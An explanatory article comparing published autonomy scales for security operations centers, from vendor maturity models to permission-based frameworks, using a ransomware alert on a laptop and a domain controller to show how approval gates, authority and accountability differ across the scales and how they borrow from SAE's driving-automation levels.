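# Autonomy levels for security operations centers

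## Security operations centers and the decisions they hand to software

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team and the tools that watch an organization's systems for attacks and respond to them. Banks, hospitals and government agencies run their own SOCs or pay an outside provider. For a long time, the work was mostly people reading alerts. Software now sorts many of those alerts, investigates some of them and, in certain products, acts on them without waiting for a person. Vendors, industry analysts and practitioners have published numbered levels for how far such software may act on its own, from recommending a step to carrying out a whole response. The levels cover a chain of decisions, and a single alert passes through most of them.

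### One alert from detection to record

Suppose ransomware on an employee's laptop starts encrypting hundreds of documents a minute, making them unreadable so that an attacker can demand money for the key. The laptop's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software raises an alert. EDR software records what programs on a device do, flags abnormal behavior and can also act on the device. An endpoint is any device where network traffic ends, including a server.

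A second tool, security information and event management software (SIEM), collects logs from across the network. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), it checks them against rules and a baseline of ordinary activity. It might connect the laptop alert with an odd login to the same employee's account an hour earlier. It can do this only for machines that send it logs. In the directorate's example, an organization collects logs from ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, which hold its accounts and passwords, and so cannot use the SIEM to monitor the other two.

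Somebody then has to decide whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. This step, called triage, is difficult mostly because there are so many alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. A vendor's survey, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organization and a mean close to 1,000. These figures differ widely and probably depend a good deal on who answered. Even 100 alerts a day is a heavy load, however. Prophet Security's respondents reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation, so 100 alerts would take 75 hours. That is more than nine analysts could do in an eight-hour day, and about a third of the SOCs surveyed have fewer than ten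 full-time analysts.

No security operations center investigates everything, so the order in which it handles incidents matters. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises against handling them first come, first served. It suggests weighing factors such as how critical the machine is, how far the attack has got and how recoverable the damage would be.

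If the laptop alert survives triage, an analyst investigates which program is rewriting the files, who started it, and whether the same account has touched other machines. Each answer suggests the next query to the SIEM. Older automation handles this badly because it follows a fixed procedure regardless of what the evidence shows. Language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their own steps and tools to carry them out, can in principle base each step on what they have found so far. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this ability, in which each system starts from one alert, searches a live SIEM for evidence and then decides whether to escalate the alert to a person.

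The next decision is which response action to take, meaning a step that changes a system to stop or limit the attack. Someone could disable the employee's account, kill the program, or isolate the laptop. Endpoint isolation cuts a computer off from the network except for its security software's connection. The team can also wait. Nelson and colleagues note that a team may want to observe an attacker for longer, although this delays the return to normal.

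A person can use the EDR console to isolate a machine, or a playbook can do it. A playbook is a sequence of response steps that people write in advance and that security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs when the playbook's conditions are met. *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement*, by John Velisaris of IBM, describes a typical playbook rule that quarantines a machine if it shows recognized malicious activity and is not a server. The rule fails when nobody has recorded what kind of machine it is. IBM's agent system gets around this by gathering context from other tools. It may infer from a machine's name and network location that the machine is a workstation, then either call the EDR software directly or hand the case back to the SOAR platform.

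With the playbook, a person decided beforehand that workstations may be taken offline and servers may not, and the software only looked up which type a machine was. The agent follows the same rule but works out the machine's type itself, so it could mistake a server with a misleading name for a workstation and take it offline, even though the rule was written correctly.

Last, the SOC records what happened. Nelson and colleagues recommend logging the actions taken during an investigation and protecting the log's integrity. For the laptop, a useful entry would include the evidence, when the laptop was isolated, and which person or program ordered it. If an agent ordered it, the entry should also show whose permission the agent was using, which is harder to reconstruct later than a timestamp.

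### The laptop and the domain controller

Suppose an agent that can isolate machines receives the laptop alert, then one showing the same signs of ransomware on a domain controller, a server that checks logins and distributes settings in a Windows network. Many organizations run several domain controllers, but in this example every login depends on this one.

If the laptop is isolated by mistake, one employee loses some working time, and an analyst can usually reverse the isolation with a button. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* lists exceptions: a laptop behind a full VPN tunnel loses contact with the security service once isolated, and some machines behind web proxies may not recover. Microsoft supplies a script to force the release of machines that stop responding. Working from home on a company VPN is common, so even this action may not always be easy to reverse.

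A single fault can also cause many mistakes at once. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers* describes how a code fault in a Microsoft update produced false ransomware alerts for about two hours one afternoon. An agent with standing permission to isolate any laptop that triggered such an alert could have disconnected a whole office from the network.

Delay is also risky. In a case study of QNET, a direct-selling company, Microsoft describes a user who opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Microsoft's Defender software isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert, with no action from the SOC, and Microsoft observed no further malicious activity. *The Autonomous SOC Manifesto* (Shuja, 2026) cites a survey of 739 security leaders which found that 56 minutes pass on average before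 anyone first acts on an alert. The QNET case is a vendor's account of one success, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done in 56 minutes, but the difference in response time is large enough to explain why SOCs want software to act. Microsoft keeps the verdicts that trigger isolation at 99% precision, which implies that about one isolation in a hundred hits a machine that was not under attack. That error rate may be acceptable for laptops, and Microsoft supports automatic isolation only on workstations, for a limited time, with the option to release them manually.

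The same error rate is more serious on the domain controller, where a wrong isolation stops people across the organization from logging in, possibly including the staff who would need to log in to undo it. CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network (CM0065)* (2025), a response procedure from the US cybersecurity agency, accordingly has responders identify a machine's type, function and user before they isolate it.

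But isolating a domain controller too late also does more harm than isolating another machine too late. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. This is because an attacker who controls a domain controller can use Group Policy, the built-in mechanism for pushing settings to every machine in the domain, to switch off security tools and schedule the ransomware everywhere at once. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who used Group Policy this way at an educational institution with a couple of thousand devices, where Defender intervened before the ransomware went out.

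A domain controller is the most harmful machine to isolate by mistake and also the most harmful to leave connected during an attack, so no single rule about caution or speed settles what the agent should do. Vendors have found ways to ease this tradeoff. Microsoft's software can partially contain a domain controller by blocking particular ports and directions of traffic while logins continue. Trend Micro recommends excluding critical machines from certain response actions altogether, which means a person must be available at any hour to take those actions.

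### What the agent can do and what it may do

Four words that people use loosely in this field come apart in the example.

Capability is what a system can do. The agent can isolate the laptop if it has a working connection to the EDR software and an account with sufficient rights. In Microsoft's product, the account needs a role that covers remediation actions and access to the laptop's device group. If that group also includes servers, such as the domain controller, the agent can isolate them too.

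Authority is what an organization permits a person or system to do. Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to name the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leadership may reserve high-impact decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for itself. CISA likewise wants organizations to settle plans and authorities for isolation before an incident. A policy might let the SOC isolate laptops at will but require an executive's consent to isolate the domain controller.

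An agent's technical permissions may not match what the organization has authorized it to do. For example, an engineer might connect a new agent to the EDR software so that it can read alerts, and give it a broad role because the narrow one broke something during testing. The agent is then technically able to take the domain controller offline, but the organization's policy predates the agent and mentions only human jobs, and nobody has considered whether the agent should be allowed to do this. According to the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a practitioner's template for recording what AI agents may do, a team without such a record has to reconstruct the agent's permissions from tool settings, written procedures and the memory of whoever configured them.

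It is unclear how often SOCs run agents with rights nobody approved, but the conditions for it are common. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools and that only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Some of the remaining tools surely only summarize text, and the lack of a defined workflow is weaker evidence than a count of agents with unapproved rights.

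Software can also have the authority to take an action that it can't yet carry out. For example, an executive may authorize the isolation of a laptop that someone has just closed. Microsoft's software keeps trying for up to three days, but it can't isolate the laptop until the laptop reconnects.

Autonomy is how independently a system may use the authority it has. Two organizations can both permit an agent to isolate laptops. In one, every isolation waits at an approval gate, a point where the action stops until a person allows it. In the other, the agent isolates the laptop first and an analyst reads about it later. The agents have the same capability and authority but very different autonomy. The approver can also depend on the machine. In a sample entry in the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, an analyst approves each isolation, but isolating any server, or more than five workstations, needs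 the approval of the incident response lead. Under that entry, an analyst could approve isolating our laptop, but the incident response lead would have to approve isolating our domain controller.

Accountability concerns who must answer for the result. That person need not have made the decision, and may have been asleep when it was made. The sample entry names the SOC manager, with the incident response lead on call after hours. Without such an entry, if an action locks everyone out, responsibility could fall on the analyst who clicked "approve", the engineer who granted the role, the manager who bought the agent, or the vendor whose model misread a server's name. It could also fall on an outside provider, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells executives to look closely at how a contract divides responsibility and liability for responding to incidents.

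### Why people wanted levels

Vendors use "autonomous SOC" for very different products and ambitions, so the term gives buyers little help in telling them apart. A practitioner at the security company Mitiga complains that every vendor's slide deck now ends on the phrase. Velisaris uses it for operations that machines run while analysts, like airline pilots, step in only occasionally. SentinelOne's *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination* defines it as a series of stages in which machines increasingly assist human teams, and puts a SOC without people many years away at best. People also disagree about whether a fully autonomous SOC is possible or desirable.

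Shuja writes that dozens of companies advertise an "AI-powered SOC", with products that range from simple alert correlation to autonomous incident response. The analyst firm Gartner calls the relabeling of existing products as agents "agent washing". Shuja adds that buyers lack words for the degree of autonomy they want and the oversight that should come with it. Shuja heads a company that sells a SOC platform and places that platform on the scale the manifesto proposes, so this account serves a commercial interest, but the conflicting definitions from IBM and SentinelOne support it. Mohsin and colleagues have a different reason for using levels. They object that many existing frameworks treat autonomy as fixed, or as either on or off, when SOC tasks differ widely in complexity and risk.

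A numbered scale is meant to fix this by giving everyone the same few terms. That may well work for comparing products, but an organization about to connect an agent to its domain controller needs more from the number. Three tests show how much more.

The first is who may decide to isolate a particular machine. A reader should be able to tell which person, or which written rule that a person is responsible for, permits it. An answer that covers only laptops doesn't establish who may isolate the domain controller.

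At QNET, 26 seconds passed between the software's decision to isolate a machine and the completed isolation. A right of veto is of little use in that interval unless somebody is watching and has the access to intervene. Being able to release the machine afterwards is adequate for a laptop, but much less so for a domain controller that has already been offline for an hour.

The third test is who is accountable for the result. That person has to answer for failed logins when the agent isolates a healthy server, and for files an attacker encrypts while the agent waits for approval.

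## The published frameworks, level by level

A security operations center (SOC) can choose from at least eleven published autonomy scales, and a level on one means little on another. An agent that isolates a machine only after a person approves can be at Level 1, 2 or 3, depending on the scale. Some of this variation comes from where each scale starts counting, but the bigger problem is that the scales measure different things: how advanced the technology is, how much of the SOC's work software does, or how much software may do before a person has to approve.

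The oldest of the scales may be Arista's *The 5 Levels of Autonomous Security*, a white paper from a networking company that also sells a security analysis tool. It is undated but cites a news article from June 2019. Arista took the six levels of driving automation from SAE, the engineering standards body, and replaced the driver with an analyst. At Level 0 the analyst does all the work. At Level 1 the tools help a little. At Level 2 software carries out some response actions, but the analyst has to stay engaged because false alarms and missed attacks are common. At Level 3 investigation and response can run on their own, and the analyst can take control at any time. At Level 4 the tools run by themselves under certain conditions, while the analyst writes the policies they enforce. At Level 5 the tools run by themselves under all conditions and also write the policies, though the analyst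 can override them. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Road to Autonomous Security* has almost the same list and puts most of the industry at about Level 1.

Most later authors kept the general shape, a manual bottom and an autonomous top, and filled in the middle in their own way.

### Levels that rise with the technology

SentinelOne, which sells EDR software and an AI assistant for analysts, has an undated maturity model with levels from 0 to 4. The company presents it as a way for SOCs to determine which stage they have reached, instead of debating whether to believe in the autonomous SOC.

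At Level 0, manual operations, a firewall raises an alert and an analyst works out what happened from the logs, then isolates the machine by hand. Level 1 adds rules that combine several sources of data, and a SOAR platform that automates parts of the investigation and response. Level 2 adds AI detection models that tune themselves and an AI assistant that answers analysts' questions in plain language. At Level 3, partial autonomy, systems built on language models write new detection rules and take lower-risk actions, such as creating a ticket or making a user log in again. At Level 4, high autonomy, agents handle everything from detection to repair with very little human involvement. SentinelOne treats Level 4 as hypothetical and thinks it may require artificial general intelligence.

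Each higher level in this framework introduces a newer kind of technology, but doesn't give the software more freedom to act on a machine. In SentinelOne's Level 1 example, a rule links several failed logins to a burst of outbound traffic from the same address. The SOAR platform checks whether the address belongs to a known threat and, if necessary, quarantines the endpoint. SentinelOne doesn't mention anyone approving the quarantine. In the Level 3 example, previously unseen ransomware is running on a machine. A language-model system analyzes it, writes detection rules, suggests a verdict and opens a ticket for the machine's owner. People then check the findings and decide whether to escalate or begin wider containment.

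So the Level 3 software has less power over the machine than the Level 1 rule. The rule may take our laptop off the network before anyone has looked at it, whereas under the Level 3 system the encryption could continue while a ticket waits in a queue. This is sensible, because people will trust a narrow rule they wrote themselves before they trust a model's judgment about a new attack. A Level 3 SOC would presumably keep its old playbooks, so one of them might still isolate the laptop. But then the SOC has one piece of software that may isolate machines and another that may not, and nobody can tell from the Level 3 rating who may take the domain controller offline.

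Iddya (2025), in *Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity*, describes a similar ladder for the security company Darktrace. Level 0 is manual work, Level 1 is automation rules, and Level 2 is AI that helps with research but that analysts don't trust to make good decisions. Organizations trust AI with specific tasks and decisions at Level 3, and with most of them at Level 4. That sounds more like a scale of permission, except that Iddya ties the upper levels to a particular product type. Specialized security agents, which Darktrace sells, qualify for Level 3, while generative AI has only limited uses there, where errors are acceptable. An organization that let a general-purpose language model isolate machines unsupervised would be hard to place on this ladder, because it would have granted a great deal of permission to a type of AI that doesn't match the upper levels.

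SentinelOne's *The Impact of AI in Accelerating Autonomous Security Operations* gives another scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and closely follows the levels used for driving automation. It puts "partial automation" at Level 2, whereas the maturity model puts "partial autonomy" at Level 3. At Level 3 on this scale, software can investigate and respond to certain threats alone and hands an analyst whatever it can't deal with, while in the maturity model people still make the larger containment decisions at that level. A salesperson who cites SentinelOne when calling a product "Level 3" could therefore mean either.

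### Levels that rise with the share of the work

Shuja's SOC Autonomy Framework, the common vocabulary that the April 2026 manifesto proposes, has six levels that move along the chain from alert to response:

- **Level 0, manual:** people do everything.
- **Level 1, assisted detection:** AI surfaces alerts and ranks them.
- **Level 2, automated triage:** AI classifies alerts, adds context and filters out false positives. It may recommend a response, but nothing happens without human approval.
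- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** AI investigates from start to finish and may take low-risk actions within set boundaries. People approve high-impact actions.
- **Level 4, high autonomy:** AI handles most incidents from beginning to end within boundaries that people govern. People monitor, deal with exceptions and update policy.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** AI runs the whole process and people only set policy.

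Shuja also gives each level a target for the share of incidents that software resolves without human approval, rising from none at Level 1 to nearly all at Level 5. The manifesto argues against ever going to Level 5, because security decisions involve moral judgments about proportion and harm to bystanders. Its goal is Level 4, though Shuja knew of no independently verified example in April 2026.

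The share of incidents resolved automatically is a poor guide to how much authority the software has, because incidents differ so much in what is at stake. One SOC could resolve 80% of its incidents automatically by cleaning up phishing emails, without ever letting software isolate anything, while another could resolve only 5% automatically but include incidents on the domain controller. The share is still useful to managers, particularly those with more alerts than their analysts can handle.

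*Humans and Automation* (2024), a review of research on SOC automation, distinguishes the *degree* of automation, or breadth, from the *level* of automation, or depth. The degree is the number of processes that a SOC automates, and the level is how much autonomy each of those processes has. Shuja's number rises with both. So does Arista's, since its tools gain functions as the levels rise and then, between Levels 4 and 5, go from working under certain conditions to working under all of them. A reader who has only the number can't tell how much autonomy the automation has for any one action.

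Both scales call Level 5 "full," but they differ on who writes the policy. People still write it at Shuja's Level 5, while software may write it at Arista's. If the agent isolates a healthy domain controller, a person wrote the rule that permitted it under Shuja's scale, but there may be no such person under Arista's.

### Levels that rise with permission

The remaining authors mostly grade what a person must do before, during or after the software acts. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, proposes six levels for all AI agents, in security or elsewhere. Reavis, the co-founder and chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the levels in January as a draft for discussion and was unsure whether they were worth developing further.

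At Reavis's Level 0, the AI gives information or recommendations and people perform every action. At Level 1, the AI can act, but a person must approve each action beforehand. At Level 2, a person approves a plan or a batch, and the AI carries it out without asking again. At Level 3, the AI decides and acts within boundaries and refers cases outside them to a person. At Level 4, it acts across a broad area while people watch for anomalies and step in if they see one. At Level 5, it sets its own goals and may modify its own behavior, and Reavis thinks no enterprise should deploy this level today.

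The other five main frameworks have no separate level for approving a whole plan, a distinction that matters a good deal for isolation. Suppose ransomware has reached forty machines. At Level 1, an analyst has to approve forty isolations. At Level 2, the analyst approves one plan to isolate every machine that has contacted the attacker's server, and the agent works through the list. If the domain controller is on that list, the analyst has authorized its isolation too, possibly without noticing. Reavis wants people to be able to watch the plan as it runs, pause or cancel it, and roll back to a checkpoint. They could then stop the agent before it isolates the domain controller, but only if someone is watching at the time.

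Reavis also suggests who should authorize an agent at each level. A business owner might be enough for Level 1, and a manager and the security team for Level 2. Level 3 might need a formal review board, and Level 4 should require an executive to accept the risk in writing. None of the other main frameworks links levels so directly to decision-makers. These approvals cover putting the agent into service, though, so the organization would still have to decide who may approve individual actions, such as isolating a domain controller overnight.

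Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), a May press release, defines four levels, also for agents in general. Gartner wants organizations to match their controls to what an agent may do, and predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps found only after an incident. At Level 1, observe, an agent can only read from defined sources, and only the user who asked sees the output. At Level 2, advise, it drafts and recommends, and people carry out the actions. At Level 3, act with approval, it may change systems or send messages, but a person must approve each action first. At Level 4, act autonomously, it acts within guardrails while people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

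Gartner's lower levels limit an agent's technical access. A Level 2 agent has no write access to any system, so it can't isolate the laptop even if it malfunctions. This technical limit, rather than a promise about how people will use the agent, keeps what it can do in line with what it is authorized to do. Gartner is less specific about accountability. Level 4 requires clear ownership of the agent's behavior but leaves the organization as a whole accountable for the outcome, so a reader can't tell which person to contact.

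Lenny Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (August 2026), the template for recording agents' permissions, has five levels. At Level 0, manual, AI plays no part. At Level 1, advisory, it recommends and drafts while a person performs every action. At Level 2, supervised, it acts after a person approves each action. At Level 3, conditional, it acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions. At Level 4, independent, it acts alone and a person audits the results. Zeltser assigns a level to each kind of action rather than to a whole agent.

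Zeltser sees the biggest change in what AI does between Levels 1 and 2, where it begins to act, and the biggest change in authority between Levels 2 and 3, where it first acts without approval for each action. The levels also show roughly when a person could stop a mistake. At Level 2 the person can refuse the action, but at Level 4 the check comes only afterward, which may be too late to protect the domain controller. Zeltser names the accountable person in a separate column of the record, which suggests that the level alone was not meant to determine who is accountable.

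Mohsin and colleagues published their framework in May 2025, the earliest date among the main six. They wanted to connect the software's autonomy to how much analysts trust it and what analysts do. At Level 0, analysts work manually. At Level 1, AI supports their decisions. At Level 2, it acts with human approval, and at Level 3, it carries out defined tasks alone and brings in people for exceptional cases. At Level 4, it runs the SOC with minimal oversight, while people govern and audit.

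Those names describe permission, but some of the details describe how much work the system does. The Level 4 system also hunts for threats, begins recovery and updates its own detection models, none of which follows from needing fewer approvals. The human roles aren't quite consistent either. The Level 3 heading uses "human-in-the-loop", the usual term for a person whose decision the system needs before it continues, but the text below it describes analysts supervising a system that acts by itself, which is called "human-on-the-loop" elsewhere in the paper. Level 2 is also labeled "human-on-the-loop", although an analyst who must approve an action is doing more than watching.

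*AI Automation Levels in Security Operations* (2026), written by Greg Stachura for the consultancy Security Risk Advisors (SRA), separates trust in the software's verdict from trust in its actions, which none of the main six frameworks does. Level 0 is manual, Level 1 uses SOAR, and Level 2 adds AI analysis and guidance. At Level 3, AI closes false positives on its own, but people still lead every response. AI first takes response actions at Level 4, with human approval for each, and at Level 5 it acts alone within a defined scope.

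Stachura regards Level 4 as the step that makes security teams most anxious, because the software can now disrupt users and systems. That anxiety is understandable, but a Level 3 system can also do harm by closing an alert. If it dismisses the laptop's alert as a false positive, nobody receives a request to isolate the laptop, and the ransomware keeps running. Requiring approval for isolation protects against wrong isolations, but it doesn't help when the software fails to propose a necessary one. SRA wants people to review a new system's closed alerts, as they would an analyst's, but the review may come too late for the laptop.

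### One agent on six scales

The agent in the last row of this table reads alerts and decides that a machine should be isolated. If an analyst approves, the agent itself sends the command to the EDR software. It needs a separate approval for each machine.

| | SentinelOne (undated) | Mohsin and colleagues (May 2025) | Reavis (January 2026) | Shuja (April 2026) | Gartner (May 2026) | Zeltser (August 2026) |
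|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | Manual work | Manual work | AI informs, people act | Manual work | None | AI plays no part |
| **Level 1** | Rules and playbooks | AI supports decisions | AI acts, a person approves each action | AI ranks alerts | AI reads | AI advises, people act |
| **Level 2** | AI assistants and self-tuning detection | AI acts with approval | AI acts, a person approves the plan | AI triages | AI advises, people act | AI acts, a person approves each action |
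| **Level 3** | AI writes detection rules and takes lower-risk actions | AI does defined tasks, people handle exceptions | AI acts within boundaries | AI investigates and takes low-risk actions, people approve high-impact ones | AI acts, a person approves each action | AI acts within limits, people handle exceptions |
| **Level 4** | Agents run all processes | AI runs the SOC, people govern and audit | AI acts broadly, people watch for anomalies | AI handles most incidents, people monitor | AI acts within guardrails, people review exceptions and logs | AI acts alone, people audit |
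| **Level 5** | None | None | AI sets its own goals | AI does everything, people set policy | None | None |
| **What mainly rises** | Technology | Permission, mixed with share of work | Permission | Share of work | Permission | Permission |
| **Agent that needs approval for each isolation** | Unsettled, probably 3 | Unsettled, 1 or 2 | 1 | Unsettled, probably 2 | 3 | 2 |

Reavis, Zeltser and Gartner each have a level that describes this agent almost exactly, but they number it differently. Reavis puts advice at Level 0 and approved action at Level 1. Zeltser reserves Level 0 for work without AI, so advice is Level 1 and approved action is Level 2. Gartner has no Level 0 and gives reading and advising a level each, so approved action is Level 3. These three levels can be translated into one another without losing much. On SRA's scale, the same agent is at Level 4.

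Our agent's place in Mohsin and colleagues' framework is less certain. The title of their Level 2 fits, since the AI acts with human approval. But in the example below that title, a SOAR platform starts isolating endpoints automatically and waits for an analyst only before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts. Our agent has to wait even for a laptop, so it has less freedom than that platform. Later, in their account of response workflows, they put host isolation that needs an analyst's explicit approval at Level 1, as something the AI recommends. They don't make clear who carries out the isolation once the analyst agrees. Level 1 is right if the analyst does it by hand, but Level 2 seems to fit better if the software does it.

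The agent meets part of Shuja's definition of Level 3 because it investigates alerts by itself, but it takes no action without approval, as in Level 2. Level 3 also requires human approval for high-impact actions, such as isolating a domain controller. Requiring approval to isolate a laptop is stricter than Level 3, if that counts as low-risk. Shuja gives a mixed system the level of its weakest dimension. One dimension is the share of incidents that software resolves without approval. The agent scores zero on it unless it resolves other incidents alone, and a zero keeps it at Level 2 or below.

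SentinelOne's maturity model doesn't separate its levels by whether a person approves actions. An agent that uses a language model to choose its own steps looks like Level 3 technology, and leaving containment to a person fits the Level 3 example. But a playbook with an approval step could do the same job at Level 1, and the analyst might see the same request in both cases.

*Trust, Then Autonomy* (2026), a practitioner's page on the framework now in use at the security company Sublime, criticizes vendors for calling products "autonomous" when they need a person for every action. The word would not fit our agent either, because on every permission scale here it sits below the level where software begins to act without approval.

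If the organization now lets the agent isolate laptops without asking, but keeps the approval gate for the domain controller, the agent moves from Level 1 to Level 3 in Reavis's framework and from Level 2 to Level 3 in Zeltser's, even though nobody has changed its model, tools or account. Zeltser's sample entry describes nearly the same promotion, in which the agent, after a quarter of accurate isolations, may isolate up to five workstations per incident for high-confidence detections. Shuja's Level 3 also fits well if the agent does enough of the SOC's other work. Reavis, Zeltser and Shuja all call this level "conditional", so the name is more consistent across the frameworks here than level numbers usually are.

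Gartner's Level 3 requires approval for every action, so the agent has to move to Level 4, with the gate on the domain controller as one of its guardrails. In the framework by Mohsin and colleagues, the agent now closely matches the Level 2 example, although the Level 3 example also has software isolating endpoints on its own. Sublime Security separates the level from the software more than the other frameworks do, since trust is the only difference between its Levels 4 and 5 and no customer can buy full autonomy as a feature.

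It is realistic to have agents investigate and act within approved boundaries while security teams approve high-impact actions. Darktrace described Microsoft's newly released Perception system in similar terms in November 2026. On SentinelOne's maturity model, an agent stays at about Level 3 even when it gains permission to disconnect any laptop in the company.

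## What the frameworks take from the SAE driving levels

Several of the SOC autonomy scales borrow their numbers and names from SAE International's six levels of driving automation. J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines those levels, and its 2021 edition was current when most of the SOC frameworks came out. Arista copied the scale outright. Shuja's top three levels are conditional, high and full autonomy, the same adjectives SAE uses for its top three.

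Despite the shared name, a Level 3 agent in a SOC and a Level 3 car handle emergencies in opposite ways. The car has to deal with an emergency itself before it hands over to a person, whereas Shuja's Level 3 software has to ask a person before it takes a high-impact action, however urgent.

### Who does each part of the driving

SAE bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning maneuvers such as overtaking, and signaling to other people. It excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

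SAE International separates monitoring from receptivity, which means being available to respond. Monitoring is the more demanding duty. SAE's example of receptivity is someone who hears a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. A driver using adaptive cruise control must monitor the road rather than wait for a warning. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat only has to be receptive.

Three other terms deal with the limits of the automation. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as dry weather, daylight or a particular kind of road. Fallback is the response when something fails or the car leaves that domain. A person or the system then either keeps driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

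| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, no driving automation** | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| **1, driver assistance** | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| **2, partial** | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| **3, conditional** | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
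| **4, high** | System | System | System | Limited |
| **5, full** | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Level 2 software can recognize only some objects and events, so the driver must supervise it constantly and catch the rest. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, and the person no longer has to supervise it. The person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to a request to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it makes that request.

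A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever one is necessary, so the person may sleep. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Brooke and Visnic of SAE's magazine group that a car that can pull over when there is a shoulder, but not on a bridge without one, is still at Level 3. A Level 5 system has no domain limits and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

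J3016 also covers who can stop the system. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging, for example until it has finished a tight curve or left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver. Some vehicles may not let a passenger drive at all, though they may have an emergency stop lever.

### What SAE says the levels do not settle

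SAE International describes the levels in J3016 as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal." J3016 sets no requirements, and a feature's level does not indicate how well it performs. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a blog post on vehicle safety, argues that a car that met only the minimum J3016 criteria for Level 2 or 3 would probably be unsafe.

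SAE assigns a level to the driving feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. It might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and operate at Level 0 when the driver switches them all off. SAE therefore advises against calling the vehicle itself automated or autonomous. It avoids "autonomous" altogether, partly because in law the word suggests self-government, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. SOC vendors have adopted SAE's numbered levels but use the word "autonomous" with them.

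The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. J3016 describes the role a person is supposed to have, even if nobody is filling it, so the user of a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user after falling asleep.

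After a crash, the level shows that a sleeping user was expected to take over, but it doesn't establish that the user is liable. SAE International warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have other meanings in law, and Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, gives the same warning about "driving". However, SAE largely adopted its levels from a scale in an earlier German legal study, "Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation", and added a sixth level.

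A level can still have legal effects once a company advertises it. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that a manufacturer that promises Level 3 but delivers Level 2 exposes itself to serious liability. For driverless fleets, SAE International lists acting as the responsible agent with police and emergency services as part of fleet operations, alongside maintenance and dispatching. The level number doesn't identify who has that role.

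SAE International issued the first edition of J3016 in January 2014, with detailed definitions for only the top three levels. The June 2018 edition defined all six in detail. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, a 2024 SAE report, early editions emphasized technical terms, and later ones included more about people's roles, including those in fleet operations and remote assistance centers.

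The standards seller Nimonik lists a newer edition of SAE International's J3016, dated September 20, 2026. It has 52 pages, up from 41 in the 2021 edition. The listing's summary rewords the short descriptions of Levels 1 to 5. Level 5, formerly "full driving automation", is now described as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive, with no human driving needed. The Level 3 description now mentions that a person must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction, and the Level 4 description mentions that no human driving is needed to mitigate risk. The summary says these descriptions are not the definitions, so the rewording alone doesn't show that the boundaries between levels have moved. It also says that J3016 is not a safety standard.

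All the SOC frameworks with a known publication date came out before this edition of the SAE levels. Shuja, Reavis and Zeltser each call a level "conditional", a word SAE no longer uses in its short descriptions. The replacement wording is more useful to a SOC because it specifies when a person has to act.

### The isolation agent as a driver

The closest thing a SOC has to the driving task is the work between an alert and a response. A person or a machine watches the logs, recognizes an attack, chooses a response and carries it out. SAE separates moving the car from watching the road, and a similar distinction applies in a SOC. Sending the command to isolate a laptop is easy to automate, but judging whether the laptop is under attack is much harder. In 2021, Wendling similarly called detecting and responding to events the tough part of the technical challenge for cars.

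Isolating a machine may not be the kind of action that SAE's levels grade. The levels cover only software that drives on a sustained basis. They exclude automatic emergency braking because it intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with emergency braking and no other automation is at Level 0. A rule that isolates a laptop when it starts encrypting files is more like emergency braking than driving, although brakes release within seconds and an isolated laptop stays off the network until a person or a timer releases it. A SOC could therefore have software that disconnects machines without asking anyone and still call itself Level 0 by SAE's reasoning.

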